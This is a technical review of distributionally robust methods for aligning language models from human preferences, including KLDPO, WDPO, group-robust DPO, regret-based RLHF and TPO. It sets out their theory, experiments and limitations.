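Even if prompts and preferences stay the same, the learned reward may differ from what people want. Training the policy makes this worse because it reinforces responses that the reward model overrates. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites a controlled study from 2023 of this effect, usually called over-optimisation, in which the learned reward kept rising during training while the score from a stronger reward model peaked and then fell.

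The KL penalty in RLHF differs from a KL uncertainty set, although both involve exponential reweighting. In DRO, an adversary reweights the data towards high losses, whereas in RLHF the developer reweights the model's responses towards high rewards and the penalty limits how far. RLHF leaves the prompt distribution and the learned reward unchanged. If 5% of the prompts are medical, a policy that answers them badly loses little average reward, whatever the value of $\beta$. A large $\beta$ limits over-optimisation, but it also suppresses real improvements and preserves any faults of the reference model.

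### DPO with KL and Wasserstein sets

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* puts an uncertainty set around the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and choices. It then minimises the worst-case DPO loss $\ell(\theta,z)$ over that set, where $z$ is one comparison. The KLDPO version uses a KL set, and the WDPO version uses a Wasserstein set. Solving either problem exactly takes too much computation for a large language model, so both versions use approximations.

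KLDPO gives each comparison in a batch a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss. This is the worst-case distribution for a KL set, but with a fixed temperature $\tau$ instead of a fixed radius, so the weight of a mislabelled comparison has no fixed cap. The reweighting can be extreme at the settings used in the larger experiments, which were $\beta=0.01$ and values of $\tau$ from 0.005 to 0.1. If the bracket in the margin formula differs by 10 between two comparisons early in training, their margins differ by 0.1 and their losses by about 0.05. The comparison with the higher loss then gets 1.6 times the weight of the other at $\tau=0.1$, and about 22,000 times at $\tau=0.005$.

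WDPO adds a penalty on how fast the loss changes as the data move:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell(\theta,z_i)+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\nabla_z\ell(\theta,z_i)\rVert^2}.$$

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so the researchers take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. Each processor handles only a few comparisons at a time, which makes the average under the square root noisy. They therefore drop the root and penalise each comparison's squared gradient. They did not train their largest model with WDPO because it also computes two gradients per step.

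These approximations cover less than the original objective. The theorem behind the WDPO penalty assumes a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, which suits sampling error better than a lasting change in the users. Neither algorithm reverses a recorded choice. If a tenth of the annotators preferred the other response, KLDPO can give their choices more weight, but neither method simulates disagreement when the annotators were unanimous.

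### How fast the robust parameters converge

For the exact objective, the researchers proved that the distance between the parameters learned from $n$ comparisons and the best robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. Their bound for ordinary DPO shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for robust DPO and four times as much for ordinary DPO. The slower rate may come from the proof method, and the researchers leave open whether a faster rate is possible.

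The proof assumes a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$ for fixed features $\psi$ and parameters $\theta$ of limited size. This describes a network in which only the last layer is trainable. The proof also assumes that the differences between the features of paired responses vary in every direction under every distribution in the uncertainty set. This limits the size of the set, because the differences vary in only one direction under a distribution concentrated on one comparison.

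### Experiments with up to 8 billion parameters

In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO's score fell sharply, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. In the second, they trained a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters on equal mixtures of two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, then scored it on five measures, at least three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

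In both tests, reward models rather than people generated the training preferences and scored the results, so the "shift" was a change in the formula that combined the models' outputs. This allows precise control over the size of the shift, but real users' preferences may not change along a line between two scores.

The largest experiment used LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote ten responses, and a reward model called ArmoRM picked the best and worst as a training pair. The researchers tested general abilities on a public set of benchmarks. The table also includes the result for ordinary DPO from *TPO*, which reports a similar experiment with the same 8-billion-parameter model, reward model and benchmarks but a different training procedure.

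| 8 billion parameters | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62% | 3% | 44% |
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 72% | 24% | 34% |
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 75% | 22% | 36% |
| DPO, as trained in *TPO* | 75.4% | 19.5% | 38.0% |

KLDPO looks far better than DPO in the first two columns, but DPO did about as well with the other training procedure. The weak DPO baseline had probably lost abilities during training. Its instruction-following score fell further, from 62% to 53%, when training was extended from two passes through the data to four. KLDPO may therefore have prevented damage from a harsh training procedure, which is useful but different from adapting to new preferences.

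### Robust reward models and robust policies

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies DRO to both steps of RLHF, mainly to protect against changes in the prompts. It uses total variation sets. In theory, such a set includes distributions with comparisons absent from the data, but in training the adversary only reweights each batch. It moves a share $\rho$ of the weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the comparison with the highest loss. In a batch of 50 with $\rho=0.2$, the weight of that comparison rises from 2% to 22%, and with $\rho=1$ it rises to 100%.

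Reward models with 2 billion parameters were trained on 400,000 comparisons, then tested on a separate benchmark, RewardBench, for how often they ranked the better response first.

| Radius | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
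| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best average gain, 0.6 points, is about the size of the standard error. The improvement in reasoning at a radius of 0.2 is larger but also more uncertain. At a radius of 1.0, the models did no better than guessing. Mandal and colleagues also report a rise from 47.7% to 71.1% on one group of reasoning questions at a radius of 0.4. That figure comes from a single run, and over five runs at the same radius, reasoning accuracy was well below that of ordinary training.

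In the second step, the adversary gives more weight to prompts on which the policy receives a low learned reward. Comparing rewards across prompts causes a problem similar to the one recording length caused in speech recognition. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no predicted choice, but it can change which prompt has the lowest reward.

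In their experiments, Mandal and colleagues added the weights to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With a radius of 0.1, accuracy on two preference datasets not used in training rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on one and from 59.9% to 61.6% on the other. Larger radii gave mixed results.

They also built a robust version of DPO. At a radius of 0.8, its accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.6% on one of the new datasets and from 61.1% to 63.5% on the other. On held-out data from the training source it rose from 60.9% to 64.4%, a larger gain than on either new dataset. Better fitting or regularisation could therefore explain much of the improvement. One advantage of these tests is that they use existing datasets instead of an artificial shift, though the datasets may differ in more than their prompts.

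### Preferences of known groups

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can apply group DRO to the preference loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest DPO loss across the groups, using the same kind of exponential weight update as for images. They also state in the prompt which group the model is addressing.

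This addition matters when groups disagree. Suppose a prompt has two responses, and one group prefers the first while another prefers the second. Without group information, a margin of $m$ gives one group a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and the other $\log(1+e^{m})$. The larger loss is smallest at $m=0$, so the robust policy favours neither response. A model that receives the group as input can fit both groups' preferences.

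Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. They trained Gemma-2B to prefer the most popular answer in a country to another answer chosen at random. They used a variant of DPO with a squared loss, which targets a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. Over five runs, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group than the ordinary version.

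This is the most direct evidence here about differences between people, since the answers came from real respondents. But it covers only multiple-choice questions, and the method targeted each country's most popular answer, so it did nothing for people who chose a different one.

Egypt and Japan, apparently the two countries that gained weight during training, had some of the largest samples, so weighting countries by sample size would not have had the same effect. In simulations with 300 comparisons, group DRO also beat weighting by size, most clearly when the groups differed in difficulty as well as size. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that the worst-case objective may be too conservative. They propose a compromise between worst-case and average loss, but leave how to balance the two to future work.

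### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues make the over-pessimism objection more precise for the case where the learned reward is wrong. Their uncertainty set contains rewards instead of prompts or choices. For each prompt, the adversary may change the rewards of the possible responses by at most $\delta$ in total.

If the aim is to maximise the worst-case reward, the adversary lowers the reward of the response that the policy chooses most often. With $\pi_i$ for the probability of response $i$ and $\hat r_i$ for its learned reward, the robust policy maximises

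$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i.$$

The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, but not on whether it concentrates on good responses. Wang and colleagues propose minimising worst-case regret instead, which is the policy's shortfall from the best policy under the same changed rewards. The adversary now raises the reward of one response by $\delta$. The best policy would always choose that response and earn $\hat r_i+\delta$, while the actual policy gains only $\delta\pi_i$. The worst-case regret is therefore

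$$\max_i\big\{\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big\}-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

Suppose there are three possible responses and $\delta=2$.

| Response | Learned reward | Probability, worst-case reward | Probability, worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 33% | 53% |
| B | 0.8 | 33% | 43% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 3% |

Maximising the worst-case reward spreads the probability evenly, even though C looks much worse than the others. Minimising regret splits most of the probability between A and B. This raises the average learned reward from 0.60 to 0.88 and lowers the worst-case reward only slightly, from −0.07 to −0.19.

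Wang and colleagues proved that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the other policy whenever the learned reward ranks the responses correctly. But neither method is needed in that case, because always choosing the top-ranked response would be optimal. The theorem doesn't show which method is safer when the reward model ranks a bad response first.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical algorithm works with a sample of them. It extends group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the sample's average. The new algorithm adds a bonus to responses that have a high learned reward but a low probability under the current policy. It also increases $\delta$ as the policy moves away from the initial model, since the reward model becomes less reliable there. It measures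 that movement with KL divergence, which sets the size of the uncertainty set instead of acting as a penalty.

The experiment trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters using one reward model and evaluated it with a second, larger one. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's best improvement as scored by the second reward model, averaged over five runs, and the improvement as scored by the first at the same point.

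| Method | Evaluating reward model | Training reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

The full regret method did best, while maximising the worst-case reward did worse than using no robust method. The second result depends on the radius. With a radius of zero, the worst-case reward is the learned reward, so a small enough radius should bring that method close to GRPO's 1.27. Wang and colleagues gave both robust objectives the same information for setting the radius, so the poor result for worst-case reward may only show that a radius suited to regret is too large for it.

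The regret method's advantage depends on the version used, since the simpler one did worse than GRPO. Wang and colleagues also used the evaluating model to choose settings, though not to update the policy. They had no human judgements of the final responses, so the experiment shows less over-optimisation only as measured by a second reward model, which may have its own faults.

### Three levels of uncertainty

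*TPO* gives the adversary separate limits for groups, prompts and preferences. It can change the groups' shares, move each prompt's embedding a limited distance, and reverse each recorded choice with probability up to $\rho$. The last limit fills the gap left by KLDPO and WDPO. If the adversary reverses a choice with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected loss for a margin $m$ is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\log(1+e^{-m})+\varepsilon\log(1+e^{m})=\log(1+e^{-m})+\varepsilon m.$$

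For a positive margin $m$, the adversary sets $\varepsilon$ to its limit, $\rho$. The loss is then smallest at $m=\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, where the model gives the recorded choice a probability of $1-\rho$. With $\rho=0.05$, the optimal probability is 95% instead of 100%. The model still favours the recorded choice if $\rho$ is below one half, and is indifferent otherwise. Training with this loss makes the model less confident about preferences that may change, but does not show it what the new preferences are.

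The main test used short texts labelled by emotion. The researchers clustered the texts into six groups, so each group consisted of similar texts rather than people. They replaced words in the prompts with synonyms and simulated changes in preference by mixing two reward functions. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Method | No shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
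|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| WDPO | 84.1% | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| Group level only | 77.3% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| Prompt level only | 83.8% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Preference level only | 78.3% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| All three levels | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.9% |

The full method scores best in every column but one. Most of its advantage over DPO comes from the prompt level, which on its own helped more than either of the other levels under every kind of shift, including changes in groups and preferences. Training with the prompt level alone also raised accuracy by six points when there was no shift. Moving the embeddings during training seems to act as general regularisation. Each level is only weakly matched to the shift it was intended for.

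WDPO, which also works on embeddings, did well in this test but not on a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model. There it scored below ordinary DPO on nine of ten measures, including average accuracy under the preference shift (85.3% against 86.9%). WDPO did have a consistent advantage in its own paper's preference tests, so its benefit appears to depend on the model and settings.

A further experiment reversed some of the preference labels in the training data. When the reversals were random, the most accurate method was one designed to correct random label errors, without using DRO. When an attacker reversed the labels with the largest margins, *TPO* did best at high rates of reversal, probably because it discourages large margins. *TPO* had little effect on the general benchmarks except in instruction following, where the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 75.4% to as much as 79.6%.

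### Images and robots

All these experiments used language models. Mandal and colleagues mention that robots may meet different conditions after training, but did not test one. The preference losses do not require text, since people can also compare two images made from the same description or two recordings of a robot doing the same task.

The uncertainty sets would need more change. An image generator receives a text prompt, so the prompt-level adversary in *TPO* could work in much the same way. A worn motor can make a robot move differently in response to the same commands, and none of the preference sets described here includes that change. A developer would have to combine these sets with uncertainty about the environment, as in a robust Markov decision process.
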